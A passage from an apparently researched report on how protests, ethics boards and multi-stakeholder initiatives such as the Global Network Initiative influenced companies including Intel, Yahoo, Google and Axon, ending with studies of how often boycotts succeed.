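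Equifax also returned to the business, buying R.L. Polk's consumer database in 2000. That database had supplied some of the data for MarketPlace, and another company was using it to sell lists online. New firms had taken up the work, much as Martin Marietta took over GE's weapons contracts, but in this case one of the companies that had withdrawn also returned.

The protest still had some value. Before the internet, brokers usually sold names by the thousand, for hundreds or thousands of dollars, which kept out many casual buyers. Cancelling the discs probably delayed cheap access for most of a decade. Manzi would have answered that it also kept a useful tool from small businesses while their larger competitors went on buying the data, which is a fair criticism of stopping only the cheap version.

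The rule about credit files lasted better. In 2000 Experian said that none of the information on its lists came from credit reports, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was suing the third large bureau, Trans Union, for allegedly selling marketers protected data from its files. An FTC official said that the agency had no express authority over marketing lists unless companies used consumer credit reports. The industry had therefore changed most where regulators already had a law to enforce. It is hard to say how much CPSR contributed to that change.

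Kling and Allen predicted in 1993 that privacy regulation would be as lax over the next two decades as it had been over the previous two. If anything, this was too optimistic, since Ozer (2025) writes in *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* that the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Most laws passed in the digital age rely on telling people how a company will use their data and giving them some choice about it. Lotus had already offered a similar choice when it said it would remove people who objected to being in its database.

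### Intel's serial number

In January 1999 the chipmaker Intel announced that each of its new Pentium III processors would carry a unique serial number. By default, a computer would send the number to any website that requested it, which Intel said would make online shopping more secure. Privacy groups feared that companies would use the number to track people across the internet. On 25 January they called for a boycott of all Intel products, with a parody of the company's logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Intel made a concession within hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*, though Edward Markey, a member of Congress, had urged the company the week before to reconsider.

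Intel's concession was small. The company had already planned to supply software for turning the number off, according to CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999). CBS News' *Intel Bows To Privacy Concerns* reported that Intel would now supply free software that set the feature to "off" by default. The number stayed in the chip, and Intel did not have to redesign anything. IT World Canada reported that the groups were not satisfied, because other software could secretly switch the number back on, and that they asked the FTC to order a recall. By mid-February, they were accusing Intel of misleading the public about the change, according to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999).

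They had some grounds for suspicion. Intel's *Why would I want to turn off my processor serial number?*, a set of answers printed in an NEC computer manual, said that the "vast majority" of Pentium III systems came with the number enabled. A customer who had read only the January news would have expected most systems to come with it disabled.

Intel was much harder to influence than Lotus because the Pentium III was its main product, and withdrawing it would have cost far more than any boycott was likely to. The chip's serial number was easier to give up. It identified a computer rather than its user, so it was a poor way to check who was buying something online. Intel left it out of its next desktop processor, the Pentium 4, in 2000.

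## Human rights groups and internet companies in the Global Network Initiative

The critics of Lotus and Intel each wanted one product changed. In 2008 human rights groups sought a more lasting arrangement by founding the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Its member companies promise to limit the harm that government censorship and surveillance do to their users, and they let outsiders check whether they keep that promise. GNI seems to have improved the companies' procedures, but it is hard to find a product that GNI changed or stopped. When Google secretly built a censored search engine for China, its own employees did much more to end the project than GNI did.

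### Yahoo and Shi Tao

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in the Chinese city of Changsha, used a Yahoo email account to send notes on a government order to a website in New York. The order told newspapers how to handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Chinese investigators asked Yahoo for information about the account, and Yahoo's Chinese operation gave it to them. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets.

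Yahoo said it had to obey Chinese law. In February 2006 its general counsel, Michael Callahan, told a congressional hearing that the company had not known what the investigation was about. In fact the police request had mentioned state secrets. At a second hearing, in November 2007, Callahan apologised for not correcting the record, and Yahoo's chief executive, Jerry Yang, apologised to Shi's mother. The committee's chairman, Tom Lantos, called the two executives giants in technology and finance but told them "morally you are pygmies". A week later Yahoo settled a lawsuit over the imprisonment of Shi and another Chinese user. Shi left prison in 2013.

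Some members of Congress wanted a law as well as an apology. In 2006, Representative Chris Smith introduced a bill to stop American companies from keeping users' personal data in countries that censored the internet. Congress never passed it, but it was pending while the companies negotiated with the rights groups. The companies, like Eli Lilly in the 1970s, had reason to accept voluntary rules before somebody imposed stricter ones.

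### What members promise

The negotiations took two years. GNI's board has seats for companies, rights groups, academics and investors, and its directors in 2014 included a representative of the Church of Sweden, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Presents 2013 Annual Report* (2014).

Members of the Global Network Initiative promise to follow principles on free expression and privacy. The Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* explains that companies should obey the law wherever they operate and respect international human rights. When the two conflict, companies should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm. For example, a company might read a government's request narrowly or challenge it in court.

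The principles don't require a company to break the law or leave the country. If Yahoo had been a member in 2004, it would have been expected to consider whether to keep data like Shi's within reach of the Chinese police, and then to question the request for it. But a company that did both and still handed over the data could argue that it had kept its promise.

### How the assessments work

An independent assessor examines each company every two or three years. Under the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), the company chooses an assessor from a GNI-accredited pool and agrees the cost with it directly. The assessor reviews the company's policies and then a set of cases, usually eight, that show how the policies worked in practice. GNI suggests that four of the cases concern specific government requests.

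The company and GNI's non-company members propose cases, but the company and the assessor make the final choice. If they reject a case that the non-company members recommended, the assessor must say so in the report and explain why. The company may write the first draft of each case study, which the assessor checks and comments on.

A company can withhold information from the assessor because the law forbids disclosure, or to protect legal advice, users' privacy, contracts or its competitive position. The assessor must say whether it saw enough to do its job. It can pass non-public information to GNI only with the company's permission, and the company gets two chances to correct the report and remove confidential material before GNI sees it.

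GNI's board then decides whether the company is making "a good faith effort" to follow the principles and is improving over time. GNI publishes the decision and a summary in its annual report, and the company can keep non-public information out of the report too. Each company must also publicize its result, in any format it chooses.

A company could therefore make some bad decisions and still pass. GNI acknowledges that its board cannot judge how a company handled each of the thousands of requests it gets every year. If a company received 5,000 requests between assessments, eight cases would be less than 0.2 percent of them, although one case can cover many similar requests. The board can order corrective steps, put a company under special review or expel it. It passed all three companies it judged in 2014 and all eleven in the 2021–22 round. These results could mean that the members behave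 well or that the test is easy.

### The first full assessment

GNI published its first full assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo on 8 January 2014, more than five years after its founding. The accounting firms KPMG and PwC and the law firm Foley Hoag carried out the assessments. They looked at search, email, and photo and video sharing, which the companies considered their riskiest services, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014).

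According to Hickok, an analyst at the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, which is a GNI member, in some cases governments had asked the companies to block or remove content, hand over information about users or monitor what people posted. Other cases concerned laws that made speech a crime or held companies liable for what their users said.

The board found all three companies compliant. The assessors also recommended changes, such as considering human rights before buying another firm, limiting which employees could see users' data, and telling users when a government had obtained it. The companies had six months to report to the board on what they had done.

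The advice about buying other firms was timely because Microsoft had bought the calling service Skype in 2011. In a 2014 blog post, *Global Networking Initiative assesses Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo on compliance with privacy*, a privacy lawyer regretted that the assessment of Microsoft had left out Skype's Chinese version. That version was known for censoring chats, so it was one of the Microsoft services that most needed an outside check.

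### The critics and the groups that stayed

*Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*, by the digital rights group Access Now, praised the effort but doubted its rigour. It pointed out that the companies had proposed the cases for assessment from a set that only they knew, and had withheld information by claiming legal privilege and trade secrets. GNI did not publish the recommendations company by company, so outsiders could not check whether Yahoo, for example, had followed the ones it received. Access Now wanted assessors to have full access wherever the law allowed it, and public deadlines with consequences for missing them.

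Some of the secrecy exists because the board that reads the reports includes the companies' competitors, and because a company would probably share fewer of its worst cases if it expected them to become public. But secrecy also removes the leverage that campaigners had used on GE and Monsanto, since they are not allowed to repeat findings that could embarrass a company.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online and had helped to write the principles, had already left GNI in October 2013. That June, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had begun to reveal how the US National Security Agency got data from American internet companies. The law stopped the companies from discussing much of this with their partners in GNI. EFF said it could no longer put its name to joint statements when it didn't know what the companies had been forced to do.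 It said even an independent audit would not uncover this. EFF accepted that many people in the industry disliked the surveillance too. Its worry was close to what Mehta and Winship call moral surrogacy, because it was lending its reputation to assurances it could not check.

Other groups stayed, though they did not dispute the gap. Human Rights Watch, which sat on GNI's board, said the assessments could not cover American national security requests or show whether the companies dealt adequately with abuses throughout their operations. But it thought assessors who could not see secret orders could still usefully ask whether a company was challenging excessive secrecy, protecting its services by technical means and lobbying for better surveillance laws. Human Rights First (2014), another group on the board, argued that where governments cannot or will not regulate, shared principles and independent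 assessments should guide companies instead. It also said GNI was "still at a very early stage of trust-building".

EFF was right that the assessments could reveal little about American surveillance. They could still help with the problem GNI was founded to solve, which was pressure from governments like China's. But a member of the public who read that Google was "compliant" would probably not know that the assessors had been able to study that pressure but little of the American surveillance.

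GNI has since met some of Access Now's objections. Non-company members now recommend cases for each company in writing, and GNI names the companies that receive some of its recommendations. It still anonymises most cases, and companies can still withhold information for the same reasons.

### Did membership change any decisions?

Human Rights Watch describes one refusal from the 2014 report. A government asked a company to block search results in its country for a news story. The company asked for the legal basis, the government never replied, and the company left the results up, so readers there could still find the story. But GNI named neither the company nor the country, and a careful legal department might have asked the same question even if the company had not joined GNI.

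Yahoo made a clearer choice about where to keep data. It has said that it assessed the human rights risks before expanding in Vietnam and then ran its Vietnamese-language services from Singapore, where the law gave users more protection. A similar precaution might have protected Shi Tao. But two congressional hearings and a lawsuit had given Yahoo strong reasons to take this precaution and had also led it to help found GNI, so the Shi Tao case may have led to both the membership and the decision.

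Google's *Respecting rights*, a 2020 blog post, gives examples of how GNI "continues to inform" the company's approach to human rights. One is the regular reports on government requests that Google began publishing in 2010. Another is its 2018 AI principles, which included a promise not to build AI that violates human rights. Google removed that promise in 2025, along with the rest of its list of uses it would not pursue. The third example is a tool for recognising celebrities in images, which Google had outside experts review before building it. The post doesn't name anything that Google would have built, sold or handed over if it had not belonged to GNI.

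GNI may have had more effect on routine decisions. Member companies have to keep records of difficult requests, explain them to an assessor and answer questions from rights groups. A lawyer who expects those questions may push back a little harder on a bad request. Thousands of such small decisions could matter more than one cancelled product. To measure GNI's effect on them, researchers would need to compare members with similar companies that never joined, which the anonymised reports don't allow.

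### Google's censored search engine

Google began running a censored search engine in China in 2006 and stopped in 2010, citing censorship and hacking by the Chinese government. In its *GNI Statement on Google's New Approach to China* (2010), the Global Network Initiative offered its principles as help with such difficult decisions but did not claim to have influenced Google's decision.

In early 2017 Google began work on a replacement, code-named Dragonfly. It would remove websites that the Chinese government blocked and show no results for some searches. In July 2018 Google's head of search, Ben Gomes, told the team that the company hoped to launch it within six to nine months. The news site The Intercept revealed the project in August.

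GNI's principles appeared to prohibit this kind of censorship, and Google had been a member for almost ten years. The Intercept (2018) reported that members of GNI's board questioned Google's representatives on a conference call, but got little information and were frustrated and angry. Journalists and Amnesty International's researchers also got little information. In this case, belonging to the same organisation as Google did not get the rights groups any more information than they could have got from outside.

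The assessment did not help either. It covered July 2016 to July 2018, according to Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, so Google was developing Dragonfly for most of that time. One of The Intercept's sources expected GNI to examine the project closely and thought Google could lose its membership. In April 2020 GNI announced that Google was making good-faith efforts to follow the principles. Google's blog post about the result does not mention Dragonfly.

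Outside groups were more forceful. Fourteen of them, including some with seats on GNI's board, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 28 August 2018. Google answered in October that it took its GNI obligations seriously and was "not close to launching" a search product in China. WITNESS (2018), a group that uses video to document abuses, called the reply "lackluster". Amnesty organised protests in several countries on 27 November. More than 70 organisations and individuals signed a second letter on 11 December, the same day members of Congress questioned Pichai. Human Rights in China's *NGO Joint Letter to Google CEO on Project Dragonfly* (2018) reproduces that letter.

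Google's employees had information and skills that the company needed. Some of them leaked documents, and without those leaks none of the others would have known what to protest. Employees circulated a letter in August asking for more transparency and a say in such decisions, and in November hundreds of them publicly told Google to cancel the project.

The most damaging objection came from the company's privacy team. The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reports that Dragonfly's engineers collected search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. The site's search box sent people to Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. The engineers ran the queries through Google and checked which of the resulting websites China blocked, which gave them a list of thousands of sites to remove. Google's rules required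 the privacy team to review any such use of people's searches, but the team learned of it only from The Intercept's reporting.

The privacy team confronted the executives in charge, and Google told the engineers to stop using the data. The engineers instead had to use searches by Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia, who look for different things. Without realistic queries, they could not make the results accurate, and Google moved several groups of engineers to other projects. Two sources told The Intercept that this had effectively ended Dragonfly.

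Google disputed parts of this history. In November, Google (2018) called Dragonfly exploratory and said it had consulted many privacy and security engineers. On the same day, The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reported that executives had ignored internal warnings and threatened to fire employees who spoke out. The Intercept relied heavily on anonymous insiders, many of whom probably opposed the project, but its account of the lost data is specific and explains why the work stopped when it did.

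Google also needed Beijing's approval to launch Dragonfly, and the trade war between the United States and China had slowed the talks. Dragonfly might never have launched even if nobody had objected. But the lack of approval doesn't explain why Google took engineers off the project in late 2018, because Gomes had wanted the product ready for whenever approval came.

The employees and the journalists they spoke to therefore probably deserve most of the credit for stopping the work. The rights groups and Congress made the project more embarrassing to revive. Amnesty International's *Google must fully commit to never censor search in China* (2019) lists the campaigning of hundreds of employees ahead of the rights groups when it explains Google's retreat, even though Amnesty had run its own campaign. GNI played a small part by giving critics a written promise to quote, which Google felt obliged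 to mention in its reply. GNI can't take much credit for the privacy review either, because a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission already required Google to run a privacy programme.

Google took another seven months to say plainly that Dragonfly was over. Employees noticed about 900 changes to its code between December 2018 and February 2019, according to TechSpot (2019), though Google denied that work was continuing. In July 2019 a Google vice president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate committee that the company had "terminated" the project. BuzzFeed News noted that Bhatia did not rule out building other tools for China. Google had decided in 2010 to stop censoring search but started work on Dragonfly about seven years later, so Amnesty had good reason to ask for a permanent commitment.

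### Members and assessments since then

GNI has kept growing. It added 19 members in 2025 and ended the year with 125, most of them not companies (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*). Its assessments have grown too. In the 2021–22 round, assessors studied 88 cases at eleven companies and interviewed 114 people (Global Network Initiative, 2023, *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*).

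Six companies completed assessments in 2025: Google, Meta, Verizon, Zoom, the African phone company MTN and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) summarises the published findings, which are mostly about how the companies organise their human rights work. Meta has a process for escalating human rights problems to its chief executive. GNI told Zoom to set up a human rights team under a senior manager, and told MTN to simplify its handbook so that local staff who aren't experts could use it. These procedures may lead to better decisions later. In 2027, GNI will publish the results for the companies assessed in 2026, including Microsoft and Cloudflare.

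Companies can leave GNI whenever they like. Evoca and Websense, two small early members, had left by May 2014, citing business reasons. Only months earlier, Human Rights Watch had said that both would be assessed within the next several years. BT and Vodafone took part in the 2021–22 assessment round but are not on GNI's list for the next one. A company that expected a bad assessment could leave before it happened, so expulsion is a weak threat unless leaving is embarrassing.

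US export restrictions changed the business of GNI's newest company member more than an earlier GNI membership had. GNI admitted AppLogic Networks, formerly Sandvine, in November 2026 after the company had spent a year as an observer, according to *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency* (Legorreta, 2026). The company sells equipment that inspects and manages internet traffic. In 2017 it merged with Procera Networks, which had joined GNI years earlier, but Procera's membership did not keep the combined company out of Egypt. In February 2024 the US government restricted exports to Sandvine because Egypt had used its technology to block news and target activists. Sandvine then promised to leave dozens of countries that it considered undemocratic, giving up much of its business with authoritarian governments, and the US government lifted the restrictions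 that October.

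## Ethics boards at Axon and Google

In 2018 Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras and the maker of the Taser stun gun, set up a board of outsiders to review products while its engineers were still designing them. The Global Network Initiative's assessors, by contrast, examine decisions that companies have already made. Axon's board probably helped keep face recognition off the company's cameras for six years. In 2022 the board voted against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, and less than three weeks later Axon announced a much bigger plan for the drones. Google set up a council in 2019 that lasted nine days and never met.

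### What Axon's board could do

*First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes a board of eleven members from computer science, law, privacy, civil liberties and policing. Axon picked the first members, who suggested others. Each could receive about $15,000 a year, though some declined their meeting fees or gave them away. Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor who later chaired the board, also directed the Policing Project, a university centre that Axon paid $20,000 to help staff the board.

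Several civil rights advocates turned down invitations to join, partly because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The board first met on 26 April 2018. *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (Segarra, 2018) reported that the board already faced a backlash from more than 40 civil rights and technology groups. They had written to the board that some products were unethical whatever the safeguards, above all body cameras that recognise faces in live video.

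The board's job was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon promised to discuss any ethically risky product with the board before launching it. Members could question engineers in detail, and by their account Axon never refused them information. They had much better access than rights groups got from Google over Dragonfly. The board wanted to be consulted before design work began, whereas Geron's advisers arrived after the company had financed its stem cell research.

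Board members could speak publicly about a product once Axon had made it public, but they had to keep an idea confidential if Axon dropped it before release. Outsiders therefore can't count the products that Axon abandoned early because the board objected, which may have been the board's clearest successes.

Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, later explained why the board had no veto. According to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022), he said the board existed to bring in people sceptical of the police, and that a board with power over the company would need more members who favoured the police. This is a reasonable defence of having a critical board, but without a veto the members could only try to persuade Axon or threaten to withdraw their approval.

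### Face recognition and the social media tool

Axon was exploring real-time face recognition when the board began its work, according to NPR's *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018). Over the next year the board considered three uses it expected to be less controversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. Even the first was harder to assess than it had seemed, because members did not know how often police took drivers to a station just to identify them, and doubted that a driver stopped by an officer could freely consent to a scan.

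The board concluded in June 2019 that face recognition was not reliable enough to use ethically on body cameras. Accuracy was much lower than the 99 percent companies advertised when the camera was moving in poor light, and the technology made more mistakes with women, young people and people of color. The board wanted far greater accuracy and equal performance across these groups before it would consider whether such cameras could be justified. It asked Axon to commit not to develop any face-matching products.

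Axon agreed to something narrower on 27 June. In the statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, Smith said Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". This ruled out selling one kind of product for an unspecified period and left Axon free to continue its research.

Axon would probably not have sold such a camera in 2019 anyway. Smith told investors in August 2018, when the board had met only once, that the technology was not accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. The board reported that nobody at Axon was working on putting face matching into a product, and that a camera's battery could not last through a shift of continuous scanning. Without advice from Axon's board, Motorola,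 Axon's closest competitor, has also chosen not to use its cameras to pick out faces proactively.

The board's main contribution was to turn Smith's technical judgement into a public commitment with published conditions. That made it harder for Axon to change course quietly, or to call the cameras accurate enough while they still failed more often on darker faces. But a commitment based on accuracy weakens as accuracy improves. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* argued that even a perfectly accurate system would turn a tool for holding police to account into one for mass surveillance. The 40 groups had said much the same in 2018. The board, which included former police chiefs, left open whether a perfectly accurate system would be acceptable.

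The withdrawn social media tool is a smaller case but better evidence that the advice worked. Axon had a new feature that would let members of the public capture web pages and social media posts and send them to the police as evidence. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* says Axon discontinued it because of the board's concerns. No known campaign, law or technical failure would also explain the decision. The main weakness is that this account comes from the board's own staff, who had an interest in showing that the board mattered.

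After a series of meetings, Axon also adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations for Fleet 3, its first product with automated licence plate recognition. Axon had already announced that it would enter that market when the board published its advice on plate readers, so the board influenced how Axon entered the market but not whether it did.

### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it wanted to build a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. Former board members and their staff wrote it, so it is one side's account, but it sets out the arguments for and against the drone.

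A handheld Taser works only up to 25 feet, and officers usually have to be closer than that. When someone has a weapon, officers often use a gun instead because they can fire it from further away. American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and a Taser mounted on a drone might save some of them. Axon's ethics board spent a year considering the idea. It ruled out crowd control and border patrols and designed a trial limited to cases where getting close would endanger an officer. Local legislators would have to approve the weapon, a supervisor would have to unlock it before each use, and Axon could disable the drones of any department that misused them.

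In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even this trial. The majority accepted that Axon was willing to build in the safeguards but did not trust police departments to follow them. The United States has about 18,000 departments of very uneven quality, and a successful trial in a few careful ones would lead to sales to many others. Members also worried that remote weapons would make force too easy to use. A research review that Axon had paid for gave them some support, although the evidence was mixed. One study found that giving Chicago officers Tasers raised their overall use of force by 10 percent without reducing their use of guns.

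The four in the minority thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities, given how many lives might be at stake. Members on both sides called the decision difficult. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they planned to publish their reasons and the controls they thought a responsible trial would need.

### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 31 May an Axon employee emailed Friedman to say the company would go ahead with Taser drones and present them as an answer to school shootings. The board, which had discussed that use only briefly and had never evaluated it, had about 48 hours to respond. Friedman called an emergency video meeting that night and repeatedly urged Axon not to go public.

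Axon announced the plan on Thursday 2 June. Drones would sit in school ceilings, and a remote operator would fly them at a gunman with help from cameras around the building. Axon mentioned the board's earlier opposition about 1,200 words into the press release. Later that day it posted the board's response, which called the decision "deeply regrettable". The response was unanimous, so even the members who had supported the police trial objected.

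On Friday Smith answered questions on Reddit and defended the idea to reporters. The Associated Press' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes Smith saying the public dissent proved "our board is not a whitewash". He hoped the members would stay and said the company would keep consulting them. Friedman called the plan "crackpot" because drones cannot fly through closed doors.

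Nine of the twelve members announced their resignations on Monday 6 June. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had rejected their advice before, but this time it had also bypassed its commitment to consult them. One of the nine, the Chicago community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the police trial, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

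Axon said it was "pausing work on this project". The Associated Press dates the pause to Monday, while *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) dates it to Sunday. On either date, Axon knew about at least some of the resignations when it announced the pause, because Smith said in his statement that he regretted that some members had chosen to withdraw.

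### Why Axon paused

The board's advice had failed by then. The board had voted eight to four against a narrow trial, pleaded with Axon privately for two days and issued a unanimous public objection, but Smith was still promoting the plan on Friday. Friedman says the board never got to explain its vote to Smith, so the company rejected the board's conclusion without hearing its full argument.

The resignations most likely caused the pause, since they were the main thing that changed between Friday and Monday. Investors don't seem to have forced it, because Axon's share price had risen on the news of the drones. Smith said only that the public discussion had given the company "a deeper appreciation" of the issues. But the wider criticism must have played some part. EFF (2022) demanded that armed police drones never be released. Without the resignations, Axon might still have retreated, but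 probably more slowly.

The vote still mattered indirectly, because it let the departing members show that Axon had asked for advice, received it and done something more extreme. The nine resignations would have been easier to dismiss if they had been over a vague disagreement about values.

Axon also gave up little by pausing. It had drawings of the drone and had tested whether one could fire Taser darts in flight, but it had nothing to sell, and Friedman thought a product was at least a couple of years away. Once the members had resigned, Axon no longer had a group of independent critics who knew its plans and might embarrass it by leaving.

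### What lasted

Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reported that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that its operating principles and reports were not on Axon's website in September 2023. Axon had also taken down the old board's reports. The company has since published a year-end report from the council, but Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says that the council reviews only a limited number of early products each year.

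Axon continued the drone project after the pause. At an Axon conference in January 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for police and soldiers, which already sold a device that disorients people with a noise as loud as a rifle. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence, proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal shootings, but did not share the analysis behind that figure when The Markup asked about it.

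In September 2023 Axon said that it was still exploring the idea and had no product for sale. It also said interest was highest "in areas of public safety" where a drone could save the lives of officers and the public. That sounds closer to the police use the board had studied than to the school plan. The resignations may have helped to make schools a lower priority, though the difficulty of getting a drone through a closed door would eventually have done so anyway.

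The decision on face recognition lasted longer. On 2 December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of Axon cameras that look for faces on a watch list. The Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that the list held 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and another 724 wanted on serious warrants. About 50 officers wore the cameras, only in daylight. They were not told of any matches, which other staff would check later at the station.

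In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) described the 2019 decision as a pause and said Axon had continued its laboratory research throughout. This is consistent with Axon's narrow promise in 2019, but not with the board's request. Smith argued that the technology was now much more accurate and that Edmonton was a field test, not a product launch.

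A company should be able to revisit a decision when the facts change, but Axon judged the accuracy itself and did not publish its evaluations, though Friedman said it should. Eli Lilly, by contrast, went to a government committee before it exceeded the 10-litre limit. Axon also acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can still make the systems less accurate for darker-skinned people, so it is doubtful that the cameras met the board's condition of equal performance. Edmonton did not hold the public debate that the board had wanted before any police force adopted face recognition. The province's privacy commissioner received the police's risk assessment on the day they announced the trial.

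Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights from" its new council but did not say whether the council had supported the trial. No council member is known to have objected publicly.

The police had planned to end the trial at the end of December, but the Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) still described it as under way in April. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital surveillance, said it was probably the riskiest police algorithm programme they had seen in Canada. In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced a new body camera, the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and a better battery. Axon promotes it partly as a way to read licences and documents, but the battery was one of the practical obstacles to face recognition in 2019, and better hardware reduces it.

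### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The council was to advise on hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning, but like Axon's board, it had no power to block a product. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions.

The eight members included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state. The most controversial choice was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google's staff objected to her public statements about transgender people and immigrants. The appointment of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived an argument inside Google about military uses of AI.

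Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within days. On 1 April employees published a petition to remove James, and more than 2,000 of them signed it. Google could remove James and anger conservatives, including some in Congress, or keep James and continue the dispute with its staff. On 4 April Google abolished the council, saying that in the current environment the council "can't function as we wanted".

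The council never met or considered a decision about any product, so its end is little evidence of whether Google would have followed its advice. Google's employees had again influenced the company, a few months after they helped to stop Dragonfly, but they had asked it to remove one member, not to give up the council. Google could still consult outsiders privately or hire them to review a particular product, as it did with its tool for recognising celebrities.

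Both companies had trouble finding members their critics would accept. Most of Axon's critics were outside the company, and its board could start work without them while trying to earn their trust. Its members also had to agree only about police technology, not every use of AI. Google chose people with opposing politics to represent a wide range of views, but many of its employees thought that giving someone a seat on an ethics council implied that the company approved of that person.

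## What studies of many boycotts and shareholder campaigns found

The protests against Lotus's database and Monsanto's sterile seeds are well known partly because the companies gave in. People seldom write about campaigns that fail, so famous cases make outside pressure look more effective than it usually is. Several researchers have tried to correct for this by collecting data on hundreds of boycotts and shareholder proposals, including failures. Roughly a quarter of the boycotts that reach the national newspapers win some concession. Religious investors and their allies have recently won agreements on between 13 and 21 percent of their proposals, often for more disclosure. Some of those companies would have done the same anyway, but the counts can't show how many.

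### How often boycotts win something

King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* covers 133 boycotts of publicly traded companies, with 189 targets. Research assistants found them by searching the 1990 to 2005 issues of five national newspapers for every article containing the word "boycott". Religious grievances were the most common, at 23 percent, followed by racial discrimination at 13 percent and the environment at 11 percent.

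Groups on the religious right sponsored many of these boycotts, so they had little in common with the church campaign against General Electric. In 1990, for example, Christian Leadership for Responsible Television boycotted Burger King for sponsoring programmes that it considered violent, sexually explicit and anti-Christian. After two months Burger King bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". King treats the advertisements as an effort to protect the company's image rather than a direct concession.

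In 2001, the civil rights leader and Baptist minister Jesse Jackson called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo set in his tooth. The company withdrew the advertisement and said it would raise its budget for spending with minority businesses by 35 percent.

Studies have found that most boycotts fail. King estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. McDonnell and colleagues found a similar rate, 22.4 percent, among 210 boycotts of large American companies between 1993 and 2009. They give 25 percent for an earlier study by King, but NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* quotes a summary in which 53 of that study's 144 companies conceded, which is 37 percent. One figure may count boycotts and the other companies, since a boycott can have several targets.

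The success rate for all boycotts is probably even lower, because a boycott that no national newspaper mentions is unlikely to have worried the company. King acknowledges that the sample leaves these boycotts out and argues that they are less interesting because they had little chance of disrupting a company. That is reasonable for a study of how boycotts work, but a church deciding whether to start one would also want to know about those that got no national coverage.

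Campaigners also choose targets they think they can beat. INFACT considered about a dozen weapons makers before choosing one that also sold light bulbs to consumers. King found that campaigners were more likely to pick companies that were highly admired or had faced boycotts before. If they tend to avoid the companies least likely to give in, the same pressure on a company picked at random would work less than a quarter of the time.

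Studies that find campaigns by searching newspapers miss the most obscure failures, which inflates the success rate. They also miss some of the easiest successes, which lowers it, because newspapers rarely learn of a manager who agrees at the first private meeting. Nobody knows which group is larger.

### Press coverage and vulnerable companies

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of press attention, and that this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. A summary by civilresistance.info also lists falling sales as a condition that helps boycotts. Monsanto in 1999 fits this pattern well. But reporters may also write more about boycotts that already seem to be working, or about companies that have behaved especially badly, which would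 make press coverage look more powerful than it is.

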